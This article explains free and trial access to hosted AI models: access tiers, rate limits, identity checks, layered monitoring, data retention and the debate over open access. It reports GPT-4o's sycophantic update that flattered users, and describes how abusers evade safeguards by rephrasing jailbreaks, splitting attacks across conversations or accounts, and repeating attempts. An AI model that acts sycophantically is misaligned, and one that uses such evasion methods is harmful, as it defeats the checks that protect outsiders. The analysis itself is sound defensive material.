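# Trial and open access to AI tools: safeguards, abuse and reliability

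## What trial access is and what a provider can control

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies let the public use their models over the internet, often without charge. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a billion people a week were using the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, by August 2026. Google runs a similar service called Gemini, and Anthropic runs one called Claude. Trial access is the free or heavily discounted access to these services that companies offer to attract users. It may be a free account, a sum of credits, or a subscription that is free for a few weeks or months.

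ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are hosted models. The model, a very large file of numbers known as weights, stays on the provider's computers, which receive a user's question, compute an answer and send it back. People usually reach a hosted model through a website or an app, while programs send requests through an interface called an API. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.

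Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared hosted access to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building and not others. He distinguished use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Suppose a developer does not want its model to diagnose illness. It could strip medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Once the weights are public, users can get around both measures by retraining the model on medicine and by passing copies to people the developer never vetted.

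### The range of access

Providers sort users into access tiers. Users in the same tier have the same models, safeguards, identity requirements and quotas (caps on how much one account may use in a given time). The tiers below run roughly from the lightest checks on the user to the heaviest. Open weights come last because the provider's control ends once the weights are released.

| Access tier | What the user provides | What the provider can see | What the provider can limit or revoke |
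|---|---|---|---|
| Use without login | A browser | One conversation at a time | Models, features and topics; there is no account to ban |
| Free account | An email address or existing account, sometimes a phone number | Everything the account does | Models, quotas, the account |
| Trial credits or trial subscription | An account and usually a payment method | Account history and payment details | The offer as well as the account |
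| Student or start-up offer | Proof of status, often a payment method too | The same, plus the user's institution or company | The offer, if the user breaks its terms |
| Paid subscription | A payment method, sometimes government ID | Account history and payment record | Models, quotas, the account |
| API tier | An account in a supported country; purchases for higher tiers | Requests by organisation and project | Requests per minute, monthly use, models, keys |
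| Trusted access | An application showing identity and purpose | Account history and who stands behind it | The extra capability, separately from the account |
| Partner-only access | An agreement with the provider, or its approval | Use by a known organisation | The whole arrangement |
| Open weights | Nothing, or assent to a licence | Downloads at most | Future releases only |

The provider knows very little about visitors at the top of the table. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* allows a visitor without an account one unsaved conversation at a time. OpenAI trains on these chats by default. A visitor can opt out, but the setting applies only to that browser and is lost when the visitor clears its cookies. Clearing them would also remove any record of past misuse that depended on the same cookies. OpenAI partly compensates by blocking questions and answers "in a wider range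 of categories" for people who have not signed in, according to its *Start Using ChatGPT Instantly*.

Under OpenAI's *Rate limits*, API caps apply to a whole organisation or project, not to each person. A company that builds an app on the API may have thousands of customers behind a single key, so these caps don't limit each customer separately. OpenAI advises such companies to set their own cap on each customer's use and to consider keeping bulk features for customers they trust.

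Free access can still be strictly controlled. In October 2026 OpenAI opened applications for a plan that gives academic laboratories in the United States up to 30 free seats for up to a year. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the laboratories still need trusted-access approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. A month later, OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026) announced a free tool, available only to approved organisations, that helps flag images of child sexual abuse for human review.

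Nine tiers is still a simplification. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates the group that gets access from the style of access it gets. Styles include sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning the model (training it further on new material), inspecting its internals and modifying it. Nearly everything called a free trial is sampling.

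### The path of one request

A provider's first control over a free trial comes at sign-up. The provider may send a code to the user's phone, and Anthropic lets one phone number verify at most three Claude accounts. The provider may also place a temporary hold on a payment card to confirm that the card is real. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a further check that requires a physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Users meet this check when they try to reach certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. All of these are forms of identity verification, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC).

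The provider then checks the question against a quota. OpenAI's API limits the number of requests and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per minute and per day, and a user who reaches any one of these limits is stopped. A cap over such a short period is called a rate limit. A request over the limit returns an error, often with a waiting time.

If there is quota left, a filter may check the question before the main model answers it. The filter is often a classifier, a model that assigns requests or answers labels such as "likely misuse". The main model then responds, and its training leads it to refuse some requests. A second filter may check the answer before it reaches the user.

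The provider can also log the exchange, which makes account-level monitoring possible. This means looking for misuse across an account's whole history, or across linked accounts, rather than in one message. If the provider finds misuse, it can warn the user, withdraw a feature or ban the account. A banned Claude user can appeal through a form. These refusals, filters, quotas, monitoring and bans make up the provider's safeguards. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded open-weight model, and the person who downloads it can remove them with further training.

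### Four different risks

Arguments about free access often run together several harms that call for different remedies.

Deliberate misuse gets the most attention. A person might use the model to write malware, run a fraud or flood a website with propaganda, and the victims are mostly outsiders who never consented. Quotas help against misuse that needs volume, such as mass disinformation, which was one of OpenAI's stated worries about an early model. They help much less when one short answer is enough to do the damage, since any quota allows at least one answer.

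A filter for dangerous content will not detect theft of computing time if the requests are harmless, as when someone uses a stolen API key to translate novels. In account farming, someone creates many accounts under false identities to collect free use or to replace banned accounts. In stolen-key abuse, also called LLMjacking, someone runs up use on another customer's API key or login. Resellers are unauthorised services that sell access to hosted models through pools of such accounts. The sums can be large, because an organisation in OpenAI's highest standard API tier may use up to $200,000 worth of service a month unless it has set a lower limit.

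The third risk is copying of the model. Hosting keeps the weights out of reach, but a competitor can still train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Kembery and colleagues argue more generally that access to one part of a model may let users extract information about another, so using a model and copying it are less separate than the keycard comparison suggests. Here too, each question may look ordinary, and the signs of copying are in the number and pattern of questions.

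Honest users risk getting wrong answers and losing service. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6 Luna, the model it then gave to free users, produced about 62% fewer answers containing a factual mistake than the older GPT‑5.5 Instant. That is a real improvement, but without the starting rate, readers cannot work out how often Luna still gets something wrong. Anthropic tells even paying customers that it may change their limits to manage capacity and does not guarantee uninterrupted service. Safeguards also cause some of this harm, such as when a filter blocks a nurse's question about an overdose or a provider bans the wrong account.

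### From staged release to free chat

The practice of rationing access began with a model that people could download. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, which it called staged release. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI put out weaker versions first so that it could notice problems before releasing stronger ones. This only gave OpenAI more time, since no one could recall a version once it was out.

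In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and had people apply for access. Approved users reached the model through a web page or the API, and developers needed approval for what they built on it. OpenAI did this partly for commercial reasons, as Shevlane acknowledges, and partly because it feared misuse.

Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" in 2022 and argued for it. He reasoned that a developer cannot control use well just by limiting what information it publishes, because users end up knowing either too little to run the software or enough to do anything with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Hosting the software avoids this problem and lets the developer withdraw a capability that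 turns out to be harmful.

One objection to hosting is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or other bodies could regulate or take over decisions about access. Kembery and colleagues were less confident that anyone knew how to make those decisions well. They warned in 2024 that loose access could let dangerous models spread irreversibly and that tight access could delay safety research, and they found little hard evidence on how to weigh these risks.

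OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free service with no application. New users had to give an email address and a phone number, a requirement that Tech.co reported OpenAI dropped in some countries in April 2024. Willison tried the service from a private browser window that day and noted in *OpenAI* that the company gave no detail about the extra safeguards it promised. In August 2026 OpenAI also removed the fixed cap on free text messages. For ordinary chat, the main check had therefore moved from before the first message to after it. The term "staged release" now usually means opening a hosted model to a small group before everyone else.

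### Free and trial terms in late 2026

OpenAI has the most generous free text allowance. In early December 2026, its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* allowed free users unlimited everyday messages "subject to safeguards against abuse", with separate caps on image creation, data analysis and uploads. In June, OpenAI still limited free use of its then-current model within each five-hour window. It is unclear which model free users now get, because the FAQ names GPT‑5.6 Luna, while OpenAI announced in its release notes that free accounts would start moving to GPT‑6 Luna on 8 October. Through a 2026 offer, students could also claim four free months of the paid Plus plan if SheerID, an outside company, confirmed their student status.

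OpenAI's free API tier is open to users in supported countries and has a usage limit of $100 a month. The monthly limit rises with the total credit an organisation has bought. Buying $5 of credit raises it to $500, $100 raises it to $5,000, and $500 raises it to $200,000. A higher tier does not guarantee access to every model, because OpenAI grants model access separately.

Anyone with a Google Account can use Gemini for free. As of December 2026, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists paid plans starting at $4.99 a month for twice the free allowance. The top plan, at $199.99 a month, gives 20 times the allowance of the $19.99 plan, or 80 times the free allowance. Since 17 May 2026, Google has measured adults' use by the computing it takes rather than the number of messages, so one long research task can use as much of the allowance as many short questions. The allowance refreshes every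 five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

Unlike OpenAI's API tiers, Google's require time as well as money. Google's *Billing*, as of October 2026, lists the requirements as $100 in payments and three days for the second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for the third, which is the highest. In March 2026, Google also stopped new customers from spending its $300 cloud trial credit on the Gemini API. The API still has a free tier, but it covers only certain models, and Google may use what people type there to improve its products.

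Google (2026) offers students 12 free months of a paid plan if they redeem the offer by 31 December 2026. They must be at least 18, pass a SheerID check and supply a payment method. Google warns that students' limits may differ from those of paying members, forbids resale, and may end the subscription of anyone who breaks the terms.

Anthropic limits free use more tightly. As of November 2025, the free plan's usage limit reset every five hours, and the number of messages it allowed varied with demand (*About Free Claude Usage*). Free trials of the paid Pro plan come mainly by invitation. Existing subscribers can give newcomers a seven-day pass (*Claude Code, Claude Cowork, and Claude Design guest passes*). In a one-day campaign, Anthropic also offered a free month to new users who signed up with a work email address.

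Anthropic's *Claude Subscription Offers Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 12 May, sets the general rules for such trials. It requires a payment method, normally allows one redemption per person, and lets Anthropic cancel the offer if someone opens several accounts to claim it again. The phone check cannot enforce the one-redemption limit alone, because one phone number can verify three accounts.

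The payment requirement is a safeguard because a card helps to identify the user, but it also brings in revenue. Anthropic's trials and Google's student offer both turn into paid subscriptions unless the user cancels in time.

### Four positions

There are four broad positions on how to set these terms. Supporters of open access with monitoring would let everyone in with few questions and then monitor their use for abuse. Supporters of quotas and identity checks would require money, time or proof of identity for each account, so that abusers cannot easily create another. Supporters of vetted access would leave everyday tools open and reserve the strongest capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking or biology, for people whose identity and purpose the provider has confirmed. Opponents of tighter access reply that such checks burden lawful users and concentrate power in a few companies,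 while abuse moves to another tier, provider or open-weight model, an effect known as displacement.

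## The case for opening a tool to everyone and monitoring its use

OpenAI is the main advocate of open access with monitoring. It releases gradually stronger models to the public and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, a strategy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's chief executive described this as "one of the most important things we've figured out" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026).

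The strategy depends on the view that AI improves step by step, which OpenAI explained in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If each model is a fair guide to the next, OpenAI argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Experience with today's models would teach developers little about a sudden leap from solving toy problems to changing the world, and they could only practise for one by treating each model with outsized caution.

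### What real use reveals

The oldest evidence for this position is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers two years of running GPT-3. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but many of the hundreds of people and groups it stopped were misusing the model for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies.

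OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles written by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger. OpenAI admitted that it had reacted slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

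Public use also exposes faults that are too rare to find in a laboratory. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million to have a 95% chance. ChatGPT has a billion users a week, so even if each held only one conversation a week, it would pass three million within an hour. Someone still has to notice the fault, which is one reason to monitor the tool's use as well as open it to everyone.

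Real conversations can improve the tests too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of real conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and checks those replies for misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that, in trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time. Only a company that already has many users and keeps their conversations can use this method.

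Much of this evidence, however, comes from restricted releases. People had to apply for GPT-3 during most of the period that OpenAI reviewed in 2022, and the pilot on long answers involved a small number of customers. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case with no outside users. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. Pre-release tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. These cases make a good argument for learning from real use instead of relying on laboratory tests alone, but they are weaker evidence for opening a tool to everyone, since OpenAI learned much of this from people it had approved or employed.

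### Shared benefits, rare abuse and a model that can be withdrawn

The argument for giving everyone access rests more on benefits and power. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, which mattered because of what ordinary people did with it. They want everyone to have AI "to use as much as they need". They also think the world is safer when many people hold power than when a few companies or governments do, because more people can then help build defences.

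Altman and Pachocki compare those defences to the ones societies adopted for cars. Societies let people drive and added seatbelts, traffic laws, crash tests and drivers' licences. The comparison supports wide access, but a licence restricts who may drive, so it also supports some of the checks that supporters of open access want to keep to a minimum. And a free account lets people use a model while the company keeps control of it.

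OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want many users. In August 2026 it described a cycle in which broad access creates scale, scale brings in revenue, and revenue pays for better models. It added that advertising can help support the great majority of users, who may never pay for a subscription. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the company's growth, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

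Supporters add that most users do no harm. A check at sign-up inconveniences all of them before anyone has done anything wrong, while monitoring lets the provider act on what a person does. OpenAI's history fits this reasoning, because it ended the waiting list for its API only once it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It is hard to say how rare misuse is. One set of Anthropic's filters refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, but that figure counts refusals and leaves out any misuse the filters missed.

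The last argument is that a provider can withdraw a hosted model, whereas a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The episode does less to support the idea that companies learn through public release. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a news summary on a forum for AI developers, the company's tests and small user trials had gone well, but expert testers had noticed that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave their concerns too little weight. It could have learned about the problem from a few testers before the model reached millions of people, and withdrawing the model did not undo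 the advice it had already given them.

### How the layers of monitoring work

If a provider asks few questions at sign-up, it has to find abusers later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists six things a provider can examine: the user's prompt, the model's draft answer, the conversation so far, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Monitoring usually starts with the prompt and adds the others as suspicion grows.

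The first safeguard is the model's own training. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that Claude learns why certain content is harmful, so that it can recognise a harmful request even when the user disguises it as role-play. This safeguard works immediately and needs no other system. But the user is talking directly to the model that has to refuse, and can keep rephrasing the request until it complies. Developers call a successful prompt a jailbreak. Shah and colleagues cited research suggesting that refusal training is fairly shallow and mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

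Classifiers run separately from the main model, so a user who gets the model to comply still has to get past them. They can also check the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. The kind that needs the least computing is a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers combined probes with separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the source of the 0.05% figure. The combination needed one-fortieth of the computing of their earlier classifier, which read each question together with its answer. Lower computing costs matter a good deal to a free service, which has to check every message without charging for any. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no single attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

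A company can respond to a classifier's alarm without ending the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer when a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. Shah and colleagues noted that a gentle response does less harm when the alarm is false. They also suggested moving a suspicious user to a weaker model and studying what they do there, provided that the weaker model could not cause serious damage.

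Supporters expect each layer to catch attacks that the others miss. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the misses are partly related. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so wording that works against the main model may also work against them. At worst, all three layers would miss the same attacks, and one in ten would get through.

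Even a perfect classifier could miss a plan that someone has split across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask any one of these questions, but a user who asks several may be preparing an attack, and only account-level monitoring can link the questions.

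Nobody could read every account's full history, so Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. The method condenses each interaction into a short summary, then analyses the summaries together for signs of harm, such as an automated propaganda campaign made up of individually harmless posts. Anthropic used it on accounts in which Claude operates a computer. Staff reviewed the flagged users and acted only if they confirmed a violation.

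An abuser can respond by spreading the work over several accounts. Shah and colleagues described a similar tactic at American banks, where customers split their payments across days and accounts to stay under the $10,000 at which a bank must file a report, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. AI providers look for accounts that share a payment method or network address, are active at the same times, or send nearly identical prompts. These links can be misleading, because students in one residence may share a network address and a small firm may pay for all its staff with one card.

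Human investigators can bring in evidence from outside the service. Anthropic's team compares suspicious activity with industry reports and watches social media and hacker forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says investigators review what the person was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. Investigators may also be able to tell whether an account used to ask about malware belongs to a criminal or to someone defending a hospital's computers, which the messages alone may not show.

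The penalties range from a warning to a suspension to a ban, depending on the seriousness of the case and the strength of the evidence. Some penalties restrict only one feature. Before Anthropic released the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance, it built a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A ban ends one account's access, but the person can try again elsewhere. Providers can also refer the person to the police, largely at their own discretion. Anthropic shares its findings with governments "when relevant". However, the law requires OpenAI and other providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

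In its contribution to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies describe their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that it builds lessons from abuse into its models' defences. Without that step, monitoring would catch individual abusers but would not make the next model safer, which is what iterative deployment is meant to do.

### One harmless prompt, many accounts

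Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical attack prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt gives Claude no reason to refuse and contains nothing that a classifier for weapons or malware would flag, so a provider needs more than the first few layers of safeguards.

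Suppose that 30,000 versions of the prompt arrive in a week from 300 accounts. Each account sends 100, or about 14 a day, as many as a busy analyst might send. A quota high enough for that analyst would let all 300 accounts through, and a reviewer who checked any one account's history would see what looks like ordinary data analysis.

The provider can see the pattern only by comparing accounts. Repeated wording alone is weak evidence, since a popular template or an app that adds the same instruction to every customer's question would also produce it. The evidence is much stronger if the 300 accounts also share a few payment cards, start and stop together, and all concentrate on the same narrow skill. Anthropic found similar patterns in what it identified as distillation campaigns by three AI companies. In one, accounts with shared payment methods sent synchronised traffic, apparently to spread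 the load and avoid detection.

Investigators then have to work out what the answers are for. The provider should leave the accounts alone if they belong to a university course, but it can ban all 300 at once if they belong to a competitor training its own model. Banning them one at a time would give the competitor time to replace each account before the next ban.

### What anonymity and deletion take away

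All of this depends on records of who sent each message and what it contained. When someone uses ChatGPT without logging in, the provider has very little information about who they are, so it can check each message but has no history to review. A free account that needs only an email address builds up a history, but it has no payment card to link it to other accounts, and its owner can replace it in minutes. In the data-analyst example, the provider would have to link accounts by wording, timing and network addresses, with a greater risk of banning people who have no connection to one another. The police would also have less evidence.

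The provider knows who its business customers are, but many of them have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they must protect other people's confidential information. However, it means the provider cannot compare today's request with last week's, or search old traffic when it discovers a new kind of abuse.

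In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* includes among its reasons an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list of covered models on 9 November. Axios quoted the company's admission that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

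OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system runs automated checks across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own computers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI now lists it among its options for API customers. Anthropic soon announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 organisations.

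| Arrangement | Where the content is | What automated checks can compare | Who can examine a flagged case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention at OpenAI | OpenAI keeps none | One interaction at a time | The customer, from its own records |
| 30-day retention at Anthropic | With Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts the model | Requests across the 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
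| Private Safety Processing at OpenAI | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys | Related interactions over time | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at Anthropic | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | A rolling window of traffic | The customer's own staff, if it chooses |

The two newer systems suggest that a provider can keep much of its monitoring without reading its customers' data. They work well if a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. They are less reassuring if the customer is the abuser. OpenAI would still receive an alert and could act on it, though without seeing the conversation behind it. Anthropic's system sends the flag to the customer. Neither announcement explains how the checks would link the parts of an attack split between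 two customers who each hold their own data.

People on free plans have no such choice. Anthropic already keeps what they type, and OpenAI does not offer zero retention on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Open access with monitoring therefore lets the public in without many questions, but the provider keeps a record of what people say, a drawback that supporters mention less often than the benefits.

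### When the harm comes before the lesson

When a developer learns from real use, people are exposed to problems before it can fix them. Shah and colleagues accept this for many harms and recommend an "observe and mitigate" approach, in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for trouble and tightens its safeguards in response. Rules written too early, they argue, can do more harm than good. But they reject this approach for severe harms, by which they mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. For a risk such as an engineered epidemic, a developer needs safeguards in place before the first incident.

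OpenAI replies that it does not begin by giving everyone access. It can test a dangerous model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model has produced, such as a tool, instead of the model itself. Altman wrote that the company should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. He also wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In August 2026, for example, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release to work on safeguards.

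Even people who helped design the strategy disagree about how much early caution a developer owes the public. Altman now calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced, and in its 2025 statement OpenAI attributes that episode to the older belief in sudden leaps. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 account, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The record partly supports him, because the staged release of GPT-2 looks a lot like iterative deployment. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that the caution was foolish, because the delay was short and nobody knew the outcome in advance.

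Staged release works well against harms that grow with the number of users and that a company can undo, such as spam or a flattering chatbot. If a thousand people have a faulty model, the company can fix it before a million more get it. Staged release is less effective against a harm that needs only one user and one answer. Trusted testers may find mistakes and odd behaviour, but a company chooses them because they are unlikely to commit fraud or build weapons, so it learns little from them about what criminals will try once the tool is open to everyone.

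Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. Shah and colleagues, like OpenAI, expect AI to improve without huge jumps, but they warn that AI systems may speed up AI research and leave developers "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Some abuse takes weeks to show up in an account's history. If a much stronger model arrives before then, the company will be applying lessons from a model that its users have already stopped using.

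## The case for quotas, payment and identity checks

A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account in minutes. Supporters of quotas and identity checks would still let anyone try a tool, but would make it expensive to use in bulk or anonymously. A student who asks 20 questions a day would barely notice these limits, while someone who wants 10,000 answers, or 100 accounts, would need a lot of time and money.

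### How a rate limit works

Anthropic enforces its API rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The tokens are permits to make requests, not the word fragments that models read. For example, a bucket might hold up to 60 permits and gain one every second. Each request uses one permit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error. A full bucket gains no more permits, so a customer who returns after a week has only 60.

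If a token bucket holds B permits and gains f permits a second, a customer who starts with a full bucket can send at most B + ft requests in t seconds. With B = 60 and f = 1, that allows 120 requests in the first minute and 3,660 in the first hour. B limits bursts, and f limits steady use. A cruder rule of 60 requests per clock minute would let a customer send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, while the token bucket would allow only about 62 in those two seconds. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which leaves no room for bursts.

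Counting requests is a poor way to measure use, because some cost far more than others. In *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a talk hosted by the payments company Stripe, Jacob Witt, a product manager at the coding tool Cursor, said that a request to Cursor used to run for about ten seconds and cost two or three cents. Now, he said, one can run for half an hour and cost $100. Anthropic therefore also limits the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a customer can send and receive. Its Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 but only 100,000 tokens of output. At 500 tokens an answer, a customer would reach the output limit after 200 answers.

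Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly traffic may grow. An OpenAI customer can get an error while still within its quota if its requests rise too fast. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These limits are meant to avoid overloading the companies' computers, but a sudden jump can also be a sign that someone has stolen a customer's key.

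Monthly spending caps catch heavy use that stays within per-minute limits. At Anthropic, a customer in the Start tier who spends $500 in a month loses service until the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner.

### How an account earns higher limits

OpenAI ties a customer's limits to its total purchases. Anthropic instead assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and customers cannot move up by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud. The monthly caps then rise from $500 to $1,000 and finally to $200,000.

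An abuser with money, or someone else's card, can reach OpenAI's highest standard tier through payment alone. Anthropic also requires a record of use, which takes time to build and which the company can examine. OpenAI used to require a waiting period too. According to a forum reply to Oleksii's *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, the top tier then required more than $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment.

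Such rules can hinder honest customers like Oleksii. He wanted to test his software under heavy load before launching it, but he could deposit at most $86 at a time, so he could not pay the $1,000 at once. A patient abuser can also let accounts age until they look legitimate, which Okta, a login software company, lists among the reasons people create fake accounts.

### Why the number of attempts matters

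A model's safeguards do not give the same result every time, because models choose their words partly at random and small changes in a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer independently succeeds with chance p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Accounts needed at 50 attempts each | Chance of success if p = 0.001 | Chance of success if p = 0.0001 |
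|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 10 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 99.3% | 39% |

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, an abuser with a quota of 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. An abuser with 100 such accounts is almost certain to succeed. Supporters of quotas also want identity checks mainly because a quota limits only the account, and only a check on the person behind it can stop that person from opening more accounts.

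The table also shows that a filter ten times harder to fool helps about as much as a quota ten times smaller. A provider can therefore tighten its quotas, which annoys users, or spend more on filters, and if it does both, the benefits multiply.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a filter has a weakness the abuser can exploit. If it does, each attempt has a two in a thousand chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, and 50 attempts still succeed about 5% of the time. But 5,000 attempts now succeed only 50% of the time, rather than 99.3%, because half the time the filter has no such weakness. An abuser who learns from each refusal, however, would do better than the formula predicts. The 99.3% figure therefore illustrates how quickly repeated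 attempts can defeat a safeguard, and is not a forecast.

Quotas also refill, so an account limited to 50 attempts a day can still make 5,000 in 100 days. But that gives the provider more than three months to notice that the account keeps asking for the same forbidden thing, so quotas and monitoring make each other more useful.

The limits on paid APIs are much too high to do this job. OpenAI's first paid tier, open to anyone who has bought $5 of credit, allows 5,000 requests a minute to its main models. If the requests fit within the token limit, an abuser could make every attempt in the table in one minute.

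### What each check proves

Providers use several checks at sign-up, and it is easy to overestimate what each one establishes.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Someone can read mail sent to an address | Who that is, and how many other addresses they have |
| Phone | Someone could read a code sent to a number | Whether they own the number or rented it for one message |
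| Payment card | A bank issued the card and accepts a charge or hold | Whether the card is stolen, and whether a later bill will be paid |
| Device and network | This browser or connection resembles one seen before | Whether two people share it, or one person has disguised it |
| Passkey | The secret key registered earlier has been used again | How many accounts its owner has |
| Government ID and selfie | A live face matches an official document | What the person intends, and who will use the account later |
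| Business documents | An organisation exists and the applicant may act for it | What its staff and customers will do |

An email address costs nothing. Providers used to look for gibberish addresses and mismatched names, but Samuel Bakouch, Stripe's head of product for payments intelligence, said in the Cursor talk that abusers now use AI to write realistic sign-up details. Providers can still check whether the address's domain is new or meant for throwaway use.

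A card gives more information, particularly to a company that sees it used elsewhere. According to Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (2026), Stripe can see whether a card used for earlier trials was later charged for a subscription, and whether the charge succeeded. It can also recognise many virtual cards, which are card numbers that a bank or app issues for a single purchase or a short time. These suit people who never mean to pay after the trial, but also careful shoppers and companies that give each supplier its own card number. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, Stripe's head of data and AI, Emily Glassberg Sands, estimated that virtual cards make up about 15% of legitimate card payments to AI companies. Refusing all virtual cards would therefore turn away many honest customers.

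Device and network checks work best against crude automation. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up to an AI video company from 251 network addresses, probably all by bots. The attempts averaged over 400 per address, so even a loose limit on each address would have stopped most of them. More careful abusers route their traffic through ordinary home connections, and a provider that blocks those connections may also block the households that use them.

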